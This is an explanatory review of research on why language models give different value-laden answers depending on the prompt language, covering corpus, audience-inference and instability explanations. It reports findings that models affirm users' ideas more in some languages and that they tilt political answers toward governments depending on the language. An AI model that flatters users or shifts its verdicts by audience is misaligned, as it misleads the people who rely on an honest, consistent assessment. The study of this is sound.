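# Competing explanations for language-dependent answers in language models

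## What changes when the language changes, and three explanations

Large language models can give different answers to the same question about values when it is asked in different languages. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2025), in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, gives an example from DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. A user who wants to join a weekend protest against new labor laws asks what to say to a sister who says it is dangerous. In English, DeepSeek was reassuring and told the user to be calm, loving and confident. In Chinese, it still suggested ways to reassure the sister, but it also reliably tried to talk the user out of going, and one reply recommended lawful petitions instead.

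Three competing explanations attribute such differences to the text the model was trained on, to the model's inference about who is asking, or to a general sensitivity to small changes in the prompt (the text a user sends to the model). The *prompt language* is the language in which someone asks the model a question, and the *language effect* is the difference in the model's answers when only the prompt language changes.

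### How models learn, and how researchers survey them

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training a language model, developers use a very large body of text to teach it to predict the next piece of text. To predict a newspaper column or a forum argument well, the model has to learn what the people who write such things tend to say, even though nobody tells it what to believe at this stage.

Languages contribute very unequal amounts of this text. *When AI feels more human*, a study of Turkish-speaking ChatGPT users, reports that Lai and colleagues sorted 37 languages into four classes, from high-resource to extremely low-resource, by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Languages with a share above 1% counted as high-resource. Piper notes that English dominates but that every major language still supplies billions of words.

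*Post-training* then turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of good replies and on judgments about which of several replies is better. Some also write down the character they want the model to have. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, intends the model to have. Anthropic says the document directly shapes Claude's behavior, but warns that training does not always achieve what the document describes. Post-training may not work equally well in every language, so two languages can differ both in the text the model first learned from and in how thoroughly post-training has changed what it learned.

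A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is called *sampling*, and it means the same prompt can produce "agree" on one run and "strongly agree" on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely piece, and repeated runs come out nearly identical. Because answers can vary by chance, demonstrating a language effect requires showing that answers in two languages differ by more than repeated answers in one language do.

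Researchers mostly measure values with questionnaires written for people. The standard one is the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as democracy, religion, trust and equality in dozens of countries. IT Brief Australia describes one team that treated the model as if it were another country in the dataset and asked it the survey's questions, such as how important leisure time is. Usually, the researcher gives the model a question with a numbered scale, records the number it chooses, repeats this many times and averages the results. The language effect is the mean answer in one language minus the mean in the other. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation of the answers gives Cohen's *d*, for which psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

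Refusals and translation both complicate this in practice. Models often decline to answer, and they do so more in some languages than in others. Piper found that models sometimes refused borderline questions in English and French but usually answered them in Hindi, Arabic or Chinese. Averaging only the remaining answers can therefore mean comparing different sets of replies. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* shows the problem with translation. It reports how seven models rated humans against AI systems in English and Chinese. The gap in favor of humans on emotional perceptiveness was 0.435 in English and absent in Chinese, but the Chinese phrase in the questionnaire meant something closer to consideration for others, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the language from that of the wording. On intrinsic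 worth, where a back-translation check found the wording equivalent, a smaller difference of 0.186 remained.

### Evidence that answers shift

Jackson Lu, Lesley Luyang Song and Lu Doris Zhang made the most direct claim for a systematic language effect in "Cultural tendencies in generative AI" (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, in English and Chinese. They ran each measure 100 times in each language and reset the model between runs, according to Dolan's *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (2026).

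The measures came from cultural psychology and covered two traits. The first, *social orientation*, is the degree to which someone puts the group before the self. Lu and colleagues had the models rate statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" (quoted in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*). The models also chose between pairs of circles whose overlap represented a person's closeness to family or colleagues. In Chinese, both models gave more collectivist ratings and chose circles with more overlap.

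The second trait, *cognitive style*, contrasts attention to context with attention to single objects and formal rules. Here there were three tasks:

- The models read short stories about someone's behavior and rated how far personality or circumstances caused it. In Chinese they put more weight on circumstances.
- They judged arguments that were valid in form and absurd in content, for example that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants and all things made of plants are healthy. In Chinese they more often rejected the argument.
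- They estimated the chance that a situation would reverse itself, such as two kindergarteners who fight becoming lovers as adults. In Chinese they gave higher probabilities.

Lu and colleagues also asked the model to recommend one of two insurance slogans, one about "your future, your peace of mind" and the other about "your family's future, your promise". MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) reports that the family slogan did better when the request was in Chinese. Another test kept the prompts in English but added an *assigned persona*, an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person, in this case an average person born and living in China. The English answers then became more like the Chinese ones.

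Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". That comparison needs some care, because the standard deviation in a human study reflects how much people differ, whereas the sample here was repeated runs of one model. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, list the original temperature setting as zero, which would make the runs nearly identical. When the spread is that small, a modest shift on the rating scale can look large in standard deviations. Running the model a hundred times also doesn't add questions, and Sun and Wang count only 4 to 12 items in a typical task.

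Sun and Wang tried to reproduce the result with eight newer models, four American and four Chinese, and 30 to 60 items in each main experiment. They found no overall effect of prompt language. In their first experiment, on whether people and relationships can change, the difference between Chinese and English prompts was *d* = 0.045, close to zero. They conclude that the original pattern was an artifact of particular models and tasks.

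This refutation is weaker than it sounds. Lu and colleagues had not released their items, so Sun and Wang had to write new ones, and some of their instructions would likely suppress the effect they were looking for. Their template told the models to make no assumptions about unstated details such as cultural background, and to pick the neutral rating when a scenario gave too little evidence. In the experiment on explaining behavior, they told the models to respond as an average Chinese person in both languages, which held constant one thing the language might otherwise signal. The averages also combine shifts in opposite directions. In that same experiment, Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored higher in Chinese by *d* = 0.54, while GPT and ERNIE scored slightly lower. Sun and Wang do show that a result from two models in 2025 does not hold for models in general.

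### Claude in twenty languages

Questionnaires are an artificial use of a chatbot. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined ordinary use through 309,815 Claude.ai conversations in which the user gave Claude a subjective task. The sample was split equally across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the site's 20 most common languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language.

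The researchers began with 3,307 values that earlier work had found in Claude's responses and merged them into 339. An automated tool marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. The researchers then looked for values that tend to appear together and compressed these into four axes. For example, responses full of encouragement stress accuracy less often, so warmth and rigor form opposite ends of one axis.

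| Axis | Typical values at each end | Languages that lean furthest |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences / responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic / English |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | Positive framing, encouragement / accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic / English and Russian |
| Depth vs. Brevity | Nuance, critical thinking / brevity, compliance | English / Arabic |
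| Candor vs. Execution | Honesty, transparency / results orientation, optimization | Dutch / Indonesian |

Claude's responses differed most between languages on Warmth vs. Rigor. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite phrasing and humor and more often affirmed the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. In Anthropic's example, two people who submit the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might come away with different impressions of how good it is.

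The four axes together capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values across conversations, whatever its source, so the figure is not the share due to language. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* specifies that this is the variation left after the statistical controls. For scale, the largest average lean that Anthropic reports for any model is 0.24 standard deviations, for Opus 4.7 towards caution, and the company calls the gaps between models small relative to the variation across conversations.

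The controls matter because the Hindi speakers and the Russian speakers were not asking the same questions. Anthropic adjusted for each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed. This removes the most obvious mismatch, where one language has more requests for homework help and another has more for love letters. But two requests labeled "career advice" can still differ in how anxious or formal they are, and Claude may be reacting to those differences. So Anthropic's figures measure the effect of language only to the extent that the labels capture everything relevant about the request.

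The labeling is a second weak point, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels and could have labeled conventional Hindi courtesies as warmth when a Hindi speaker would barely notice them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic checked the labels by hand and with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but still does not rule out some bias.

Anthropic says it does not know the cause. It notes that some languages have far more training data than others, so training for consistent values may work better in those languages. The kind of text may also differ, with professional writing overrepresented in some languages. Anthropic also suggests that Claude may follow each language's conversational norms, and it wants to investigate whether signals about the user's age, profession or region play a part.

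### Evidence that most answers stay put

Piper's own test suggests the opposite. Piper wrote 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, some copied from it and some recast as requests for advice, and paid human translators to put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each answered every question three times in all six languages, giving 810 answers in total.

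Most of the answers barely changed between languages. A woman who wrote that her husband had hit her was told in every language that it was not her fault and where to find help. A parent who did not accept a gay son got nearly the same advice in every language. All the models strongly disagreed, in all six languages, that a son's education should come before a daughter's, a view that many people around the world hold. Answers to the protest question differed mainly for DeepSeek, since ChatGPT also gave advice on protesting when asked in Chinese.

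Open-ended questions produced more variation. When Piper asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put good manners first in Chinese, but tolerance and respect first in English. DeepSeek, also answering in Chinese, consistently put tolerance and respect first, which doesn't fit the familiar cultural explanation for ChatGPT's answers. Piper cautions against being too quick to explain such differences by culture, because they are often random variation.

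Three runs can reveal only large shifts, however. If a model gives some answer nine times in ten in English and six times in ten in Chinese, there is still about a one in five chance that all three Chinese runs will return that answer, making the two languages look alike. Several of the questions also concern matters, such as domestic violence, on which developers have probably trained their models to give one firm response. Piper noticed that, in a chat window, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned about the question in English before writing its reply in the other language. This may also explain the uniformity, since the prompt language may have had little chance to influence the substance of the reply.

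Piper's results and Anthropic's can be reconciled because Piper mostly compared verdicts, such as whether daughters deserve the same schooling, while Anthropic compared manner, such as how much Claude encourages or corrects. A model can give the same verdict in Hindi and Russian but deliver it much more gently in one of them. An adequate explanation has to account for why some models shift and others do not, and why tone seems to shift more readily than opinion on contested moral questions.

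### Three routes from language to answer

The *corpus explanation* holds that the text in each language carries values, which the model reproduces when it works in that language. Chinese text in the training data mostly continues the way Chinese writers would continue it, so a Chinese prompt makes those continuations, and the attitudes in them, more likely. Lu and colleagues favor this account. The attitudes may differ from those of ordinary speakers, because whoever publishes most in a language contributes most to its text, and the training data of language models include news that the Chinese state scripted. On this view, the user's identity doesn't matter, so a question in Spanish would draw on the same Spanish text whether it came from Madrid or Lima.

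According to the *audience explanation*, the model uses the prompt's language as a clue about the user. It infers from a Chinese prompt that the user is probably Chinese, and gives the answer that such a person is likely to hold or want. People do something similar when they discuss religion differently with a grandmother and with a colleague, without changing their minds. Post-training could well strengthen this habit, because it rewards replies that suit the person asking. On this explanation, the language matters only for what it reveals about the user, so any other clue to the same fact, such as a sentence saying where the user lives, should affect the answer at least as much.

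According to the *instability explanation*, there is little cultural pattern to account for. Translating a question changes every word of the prompt, and models are known to change their answers after much smaller edits, such as reordering the answer options. If a model has no stable values, a translated question will often get a different answer just because the text is different. Some of those differences will match a stereotype by chance, and researchers who expect the stereotype will notice them. Sun and Wang interpret the Chinese-English results in a similar way.

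The three explanations overlap more than they seem to. A model learns about Chinese users from text, much of it written by Chinese people for Chinese readers. It learns about values and audiences from the same text, so even a shift caused by the model's assumptions about its audience comes from the training corpus. The persona test by Lu and colleagues shows how hard it is to distinguish the explanations. When the model was given the role of a person in China, its English answers moved towards its Chinese ones. Perhaps the Chinese language and the Chinese persona both evoke the same picture of a Chinese person, as the audience explanation would suggest. But English text also contains a great deal about what Chinese people think, and a model could reach similar answers by drawing on that text to play the role.

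A regular pattern doesn't prove that a model has values of its own, either. A model that always gave collectivist answers in Chinese and individualist answers in English would be perfectly predictable, but it would have no position that it held in both languages. Random variation and the lack of a language-independent view are different kinds of instability, so evidence against random variation doesn't show that the model has such a view.

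A model's advice may change without any change in its values. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek may discourage protest because Chinese text about protests tends to be discouraging. Or it may infer that a person writing in Chinese probably lives in China, where protesting is riskier, and apply the same concern for safety that it would apply to anyone.

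## The case that each language's texts carry their own values

The corpus explanation follows from how pretraining works. A model learns to predict *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, without distinguishing what a sentence reports from the attitude it expresses. If Chinese newspapers usually follow the name of a party congress with praise, the model learns to do the same after the Chinese tokens for that name. The English name consists of different tokens, and English-language newspapers follow it with different text.

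Training texts can make a model's answers depend on language only if texts in different languages express different attitudes and what the model learns from one language does not transfer fully to the others. With full transfer, the model would blend its sources and give the same answer in every language.

### Who writes the text

Governments publish a lot, and state-owned outlets often make their articles free to read. To find out how much of this material reaches training data, Li, Haider and colleagues extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages for training language models (*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, 2026). They count both government-controlled outlets and independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, as state media.

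In some smaller languages, these outlets supply a substantial share of the collection's pages: 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. State media account for 7.0% of the pages in Latin-script Serbian, nearly all from government-controlled outlets, and 7.7% in Norwegian Nynorsk, all from independent ones.

The mix of texts also changes when publishers block the programs that collect web pages. Among English-language state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last jump to blocking by independent outlets. But state media made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, so a model has plenty of other English text to learn from.

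For Chinese, the share was just 0.2%. But Li and colleagues identified state media by web address, which misses official wording that other sites copy.

### Six studies of state media

The most extensive evidence for the corpus explanation comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues' *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They argue that governments already influence chatbots they neither own nor regulate, because text those governments control ends up in the training data. Their six studies support different parts of this argument.

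| Study | What the researchers did | What the result can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched a public training dataset for text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected | Such text is in data that developers use |
| 2 | Had commercial models complete phrases typical of that text | The models probably saw it in training |
| 3 | Trained an open model further on different kinds of Chinese text | The text causes a change in answers, in that model |
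| 4 | Put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and English | Prompt language causes a change in answers, for unknown reasons |
| 5 | Repeated study 4 with questions from real users | The same, for realistic questions |
| 6 | Compared the language effect across 37 countries | The effect correlates with press freedom |

In the first study, the researchers compared two collections of articles with 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a cleaned dataset derived from Common Crawl. One collection held 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. The researchers counted a match when two documents shared enough five-word sequences. Even among the weakest matches, research assistants judged at least 85.6% to involve copying.

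About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword, while the rate for documents about soccer or the weather was near the average. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, which probably explains why counting by web address turns up so little.

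OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data, so the second study tested their models for memorized text. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially typical of the state material and gave five models the first ten words of each. The models closely reproduced the rest of between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they did for phrases typical of other Chinese web text, even though the official phrases were harder to guess. In a sample of web text, 6.47% of the official openings had only one possible ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones.

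Neither study shows that this text changes what a model says about politics. Researchers had previously studied this by comparing finished models, and Waight and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favored the country where they were developed. Their own comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o fits this pattern, since DeepSeek gave the more favorable answer to 99% of the questions about China. Such comparisons can't isolate the effect of pretraining text, because Chinese regulators oversee DeepSeek's developer and the two companies do their post-training differently.

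### Changing the training text

The third study changes the text and keeps everything else about the model the same. Waight and colleagues started with Llama 2 13B, a model with 13 billion parameters that anyone can download and that had seen very little Chinese. They gave three copies additional pretraining, each on 64,000 examples of a different kind of text:

- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
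- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, with a similar mix of topics, years and lengths
- ordinary Chinese web pages, after removing those that resembled the state material

Each copy, along with a copy of the original model, then received the same short post-training on instructions, mostly in English. The researchers asked the models 144 questions about China, in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether the retrained model or the original gave the more favorable answer to each. If the extra text made no difference, the retrained model would win about half the time. After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, it won almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also raised the win rate, but less.

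The answers differed in substance. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages both answered yes. The model trained on unscripted state news answered no and described the political system as a hybrid. The one trained on scripted news described China as a democratic country whose system reflects "people's democracy".

The change also depended on the language of the question. Answers about China became more favorable in English too, but less than in Chinese. Among the other languages tested, scripted news had the strongest effect in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. This order matches how much each language's tokens overlap with those of the simplified Chinese training text. Answers in Vietnamese, which uses the Latin alphabet, changed less, even though Vietnam borders China and has a ruling Communist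 party. Answers about countries other than China changed much less, so the extra training did not simply make the model more positive about everything.

The study shows that training on such text can shift a model's political answers, and that most of the shift is confined to the language of the text. It doesn't establish how large the shift would be in a commercial model, because Llama was trained on the Chinese articles at the end of its pretraining, and models tend to retain recent material better. Repeating the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions, but the effect was weaker when the researchers translated the post-training instructions into Chinese. Commercial models receive far more post-training than the 6,706 examples used here, and if much of it is in Chinese, it may suppress part of the effect of pretraining.

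The result for ordinary web pages complicates the argument about governments. If any Chinese text makes a model more favorable to China, some of the effect may reflect what Chinese people choose to write, or censorship that removes critical pages without leaving official phrases for a search to match, or both. The corpus explanation doesn't depend on which is right, because it requires only that Chinese text carry attitudes that English text lacks. The larger effect of scripted news shows that the content of the text matters, not only its language.

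### Commercial models in Chinese and in other languages

In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which prompt had produced which answer. On 70 questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is no different from guessing.

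That second average combines some questions about other countries on which most assistants preferred the Chinese-prompted answer with others on which most preferred the English-prompted one. Waight and colleagues connect this split to real differences between countries, because in a larger test some models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. But chance could produce the same split, since two answers to one question can easily differ in tone, and careful readers would then agree on which was warmer. Chance is a much poorer explanation for the consistent lean on questions about China.

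The larger test covered six countries with 828 questions and used a language model as the judge. On questions about China, the Chinese prompt produced the more favorable answer 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The figures were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Using human labels to correct the judge's errors left the results largely unchanged.

The researchers had asked the models whether an institution is a "rubber stamp", which people rarely ask a chatbot. The fifth study therefore used 952 real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the commercial models still gave more favorable answers in Chinese.

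In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues extended the comparison to 37 countries. They chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that one government's media could plausibly dominate the text in it. They asked four models roughly 134 questions about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in both the national language and English. The lower a country ranked for press freedom, the more likely its language was to produce the answer more favorable to its government. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

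This is a correlation across 37 countries, which may differ in many ways besides press freedom, such as how readily people criticize their government or how much post-training their language receives. To check whether models are simply more positive in some languages, the researchers asked about the United States and China instead, and the relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared. The original relationship held when they replaced English with Spanish as the comparison language, but it was much weaker for questions about individual leaders.

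The models in these audits date from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues reran studies 2, 4 and 6 on the newest models available when the paper appeared, and report on a companion website that the results replicate.

### Chinese text or Chinese readers?

In studies 4 and 5, the researchers changed only the prompt language, so the language caused the difference in answers. The studies don't show how, and the audience explanation predicts the same results.

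Study 6 has the same problem, more severely. A language spoken almost entirely in one country is useful for studying the influence of that country's media, but it is also a strong clue to where the user lives. Someone who writes in Turkmen is very likely to be from Turkmenistan, whereas someone who writes in Spanish could be from any of about twenty countries. Choosing languages with a single home country therefore strengthens the effects that the corpus and audience explanations each predict.

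A smaller study in the same paper illustrates this with vaccination schedules, where no propaganda is involved. The researchers asked three models at what age children should receive particular vaccine doses, using the main languages of 59 countries. When a country's schedule differed from the American one, the models were more likely to give the local age when a larger share of the language's speakers lived there. For GPT-4o, the estimated chance rose from about 8% for a country with 60% of the speakers to almost 17% for one with 98%. Perhaps text in a language concentrated in one country mostly repeats that country's official health advice, or the model can more easily tell which schedule a parent needs. Local answers were still rare. Across all languages, the models gave the American age between 64.8% and 77.8% of the time, partly because many countries use the same schedule.

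In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) found a broader cultural pattern that is equally hard to interpret. They wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, without any cultural details. Five models answered in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. They then translated the answers into English and had another model assign each to one of six cultures. It usually chose the culture associated with the answer's original language.

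Qwen3-14B, one of the models, also answered factual questions about the cultures of 29 regions. Its accuracy differed significantly between languages, but not between versions of the questions with different random strings attached. This suggests that the differences between languages did not arise just because the prompt had changed.

Jain and Chopra suspect that the cause is the amount of pretraining text about each culture in each language, but they didn't vary that text. An answer in Hindi that mentions an Indian bank may simply be more useful to someone who writes in Hindi. Their results also show that a difference between languages need not come from pretraining. Two of the five models, Sarvam-m and Magistral, are modified versions of the same model from the French company Mistral, but Sarvam-m gave its better answers in English and Hindi, while Magistral did better in English, Chinese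 and Portuguese.

The results of the third study by Waight and colleagues are harder to explain by an inferred audience. The modified Llama models had received little of the post-training that teaches a chatbot to please its user, and the versions differed only in the text they had read. If training had only taught them to produce answers that Chinese readers like, their English answers about China would have no obvious reason to change too. The study shows that text can have this effect, but not that the same process accounts for the answers of GPT-4o or Claude. Training a large model twice, with and without the state material, would be a much better test, but Waight and colleagues consider it too expensive.

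### Why so little passes between languages

The corpus explanation also requires that what a model learns from text in one language stays largely within that language. This is surprising at first, because the same parameters process every language, and a bilingual person who reads a fact in Arabic can usually repeat it in English.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested this with 2,048 invented facts, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They trained a model from scratch on equal amounts of English and Arabic and inserted documents that stated these facts. A given fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in English and, independently, 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in Arabic. Multiple-choice questions in both languages then tested what the model had learned. To separate the contributions of the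 two languages, the researchers fitted this equation:

accuracy = α + β₁N₁ + β₂N₂

Here N₁ is the number of times the fact appeared in the language of the question, and N₂ is the number of times it appeared in the other language. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ give the accuracy gained per appearance in each language. The ratio β₂/β₁ therefore measures how much an appearance in the other language helps, relative to one in the language of the question. It would be 100% if facts were shared perfectly between the languages.

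For the English-Arabic model, with 360 million parameters, the ratio was 0.9%. At that rate, about 110 readings of a fact in the other language would help the model as much as one reading in the language of the question. For English and Russian the figure was 1.9%, and for a model with 7 billion parameters it was 5.9%. Mixing words from both languages into the same documents hardly helped, and neither did training the model to represent equivalent passages similarly.

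Differences in grammar, script or subject matter could each prevent a model from transferring what it learns in one language to another. To rule these out, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that each used its own set of tokens. The model learned the structure of English separately for each copy, with no measurable transfer between them, even when both contained the same documents. Transfer rose to 8.6% when the researchers forced matching tokens to share a fifth of their internal representation, and to 82.7% when they forced them to share half.

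So separate tokens are enough to keep knowledge apart, but they are probably not the only reason it stays apart in real languages. When Gaber and colleagues replaced Arabic words one by one with English equivalents, transfer rose to as much as 12.6%, 14 times the original figure. That is still far from complete, though word-by-word translation is a crude way to join two languages.

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied the question using real facts. They took a small model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text, after deleting every sentence that mentioned any of 437 chosen subjects, such as Albert Einstein. The model could then know about these subjects only from English. They tested it with five plausible answers per question, so that a Persian name alone, for instance, would not give away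 which Iranian city was correct.

Of the facts that this model got right in English, it got 39.9% right in Persian. With the complete Persian text, the figure was 59.7%, and deleting a similar amount of unrelated text did not lower it. The original English model, which had never trained on Persian, scored 27.5%, presumably by guessing and using superficial clues. Transfer from English therefore added only about 12 percentage points.

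Oji and colleagues found somewhat more sharing than Gaber and colleagues did, and frequency may explain part of the difference. Gaber and colleagues' invented facts appeared at most 1,000 times in a language, whereas a typical subject of general interest in Oji and colleagues' Persian study appeared 196,000 times in the English text. Transfer was close to guessing for subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in English and reached about half for the most common ones.

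Subjects from Iranian culture appeared a median of only 284 times, and facts about them transferred at 25.0%, compared with 41.5% for general facts. The lower figure is shaky because the model knew only about 24 of the 114 Iranian facts in English, so it rests on roughly six correct answers. But the general pattern makes sense. Texts in other languages often give the least coverage to what is most distinctive about a culture, so a model has the fewest chances to learn it from them.

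Both teams used models far smaller than commercial chatbots. In the experiments with invented facts, the larger model shared more between languages, which suggests that larger models should show smaller language effects. Waight and colleagues found the opposite for questions about China. The gap between Chinese and English was wider for Opus than for Sonnet, and wider for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5. Larger models may learn the attitudes in each language more thoroughly, or they may be better at inferring who is asking. The comparison includes only two pairs of models, and the models in each pair differ in more than size.

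### From facts to values

All of these transfer experiments concern facts. It is an inference that values stay bound to a language in the same way, and they might well behave differently. An invented fact may appear in only one language, but every major language contains arguments both for obeying one's parents and for going one's own way, so a model can learn both attitudes from Chinese alone. Languages differ in how often each attitude appears and in what situations, and these experiments don't measure how well such tendencies transfer.

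Some of what a model learns in one language does transfer easily to others. Llama learned to answer questions by training on mostly English instructions, and could then answer them in Chinese. If values transfer more like this general skill than like isolated facts, English post-training could make a model's values similar in every language. That would fit Piper's finding that most verdicts barely changed.

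The Llama experiment is again the best evidence that attitudes can stay within a language, because favorability towards a government is closer to a value than a fact such as who sold a bicycle is. The change in favorability was largest in Chinese and spread mainly to languages with similar tokens, much as the work on invented facts would suggest. But the experiment covered only one political subject, so it provides little evidence about whether a model would become more collectivist or more religious in another language.

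Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, came closer to such broad cultural differences. They trained 40 small models, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages, including Chinese, Persian and German. They measured where 1,000 English concepts fell along 50 contrasts inside each model, such as individual versus collective or, for a wedding dress, red versus white. To estimate ordinary variation, they compared English-only models with different random starting points. Adding a second language moved the English concepts by more than this variation, whether the models were matched on the amount of English in training or on the number of training steps.

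This finding supports the idea that a language's text carries associations as well as facts. It also shows that some of these associations reach English, which the simplest corpus explanation would not predict. If Chinese text also changes how a model treats English concepts, comparing the model's Chinese and English answers will understate the influence of Chinese text, because both sets of answers reflect it. However, Mukherjee and colleagues measured internal representations, not answers, and did not test whether the concepts moved towards the views of speakers of the added language.

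The corpus explanation may also explain why tone seems to vary more than opinion. Conventions of politeness affect almost every exchange in a language, so they appear throughout the pretraining data, while contested moral questions come up far less often. On this account, the warmth that Anthropic found in Claude's Hindi replies would come from the way people write Hindi. But it could equally come from a model adjusting its manners to suit a Hindi-speaking user.

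## The case that the model adapts to the audience it infers

A model can adjust its manners to a Hindi-speaking user only if it can infer who the user is. Pretraining gives it plenty of practice at making such inferences. If a forum post contains the words "My parents want me to", the likely continuation is different for a teenager in Delhi preparing for an engineering exam than for a forty-year-old in Ohio. Spelling, slang and the name of the forum help distinguish the two, and a model that uses these clues predicts better. The intended reader also affects what comes next, since people describe the same illness differently to a doctor and to a child.

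In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay published by Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build a general account of AI assistants on this idea. They argue that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or *personas*, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly talk to that character. Formally, the *persona selection model* treats pretraining as producing a probability distribution over personas, which post-training updates as evidence updates a set of hypotheses. For example, each polite reply in the training examples makes polite personas more probable and rude ones less so. Because the result is still a distribution, the text of a conversation can shift it further, and the Assistant's character may vary with context.

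In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began answering unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance by stating that the United States has 38 states. The bird names and the state count are connected only because the same sort of person would say both. A prompt in Hindi might similarly evoke a certain sort of person. However, the bird names changed the model through further training, whereas the language of a prompt affects only one conversation. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behavior their account explains.

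People probably give higher ratings to replies that fit their circumstances and share their assumptions, so post-training would also reward the model for using what it infers about them.

### Speaking as the audience or speaking to it

The audience explanation has two versions. In the *speaker version*, a Hindi prompt changes the character the model plays, so it gives the opinion of a typical Hindi speaker. In the *accommodation version*, the model remains the same assistant but adjusts its answer to suit a user who is probably Indian, much as a doctor might give different advice to patients with different family circumstances.

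The versions make different predictions about a user who writes in Hindi but mentions being a Swede learning the language. If the model accommodates its users, its answer should suit a Swede. If it speaks as a typical Hindi speaker, the user's nationality matters much less, and changing the answer would require assigning the model a persona. The persona test by Lu and colleagues, which had the model answer as a person from China, is therefore relevant mainly to the speaker version. So is *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which reports that Chinese prompts and an assigned Chinese persona each moved models' survey answers away from those of Americans and towards those of Chinese respondents.

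The speaker version is also hard to separate from the corpus explanation, because the model learns what a typical Hindi speaker thinks largely from Hindi text. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama on Chinese state news, they may have changed either what the model tends to write in Chinese or how it represents a Chinese writer. An English prompt that evokes the same writer should have the same effect only in the second case.

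### The audience formula

If language affects the answer only through the audience, the probability of an answer is:

P(answer | question, language) = Σₐ P(a | question, language) × P(answer | question, a)

Here *a* is a possible audience, and Σ means adding up the results for all possible audiences. The first factor is the probability that the model assigns to an audience after reading the prompt. The second is the probability that it gives the answer in question to that audience. (In the speaker version, *a* is the person the model speaks as.)

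Take the statement that adult children should live near their parents, with invented numbers. Suppose the model agrees with a probability of 0.8 if the audience is Indian and 0.4 otherwise. A Hindi prompt makes an Indian audience 95% likely, and an English prompt makes it 10% likely. The probability of agreement is then:

- in Hindi, 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.78
- in English, 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.4 = 0.44

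The language effect is the difference, 0.34. With only two audiences, it equals (0.95 − 0.10) × (0.8 − 0.4). The first factor is how much the language changes the model's guess about the audience, and the second is how much the audience changes the answer. If either is zero, there is no language effect.

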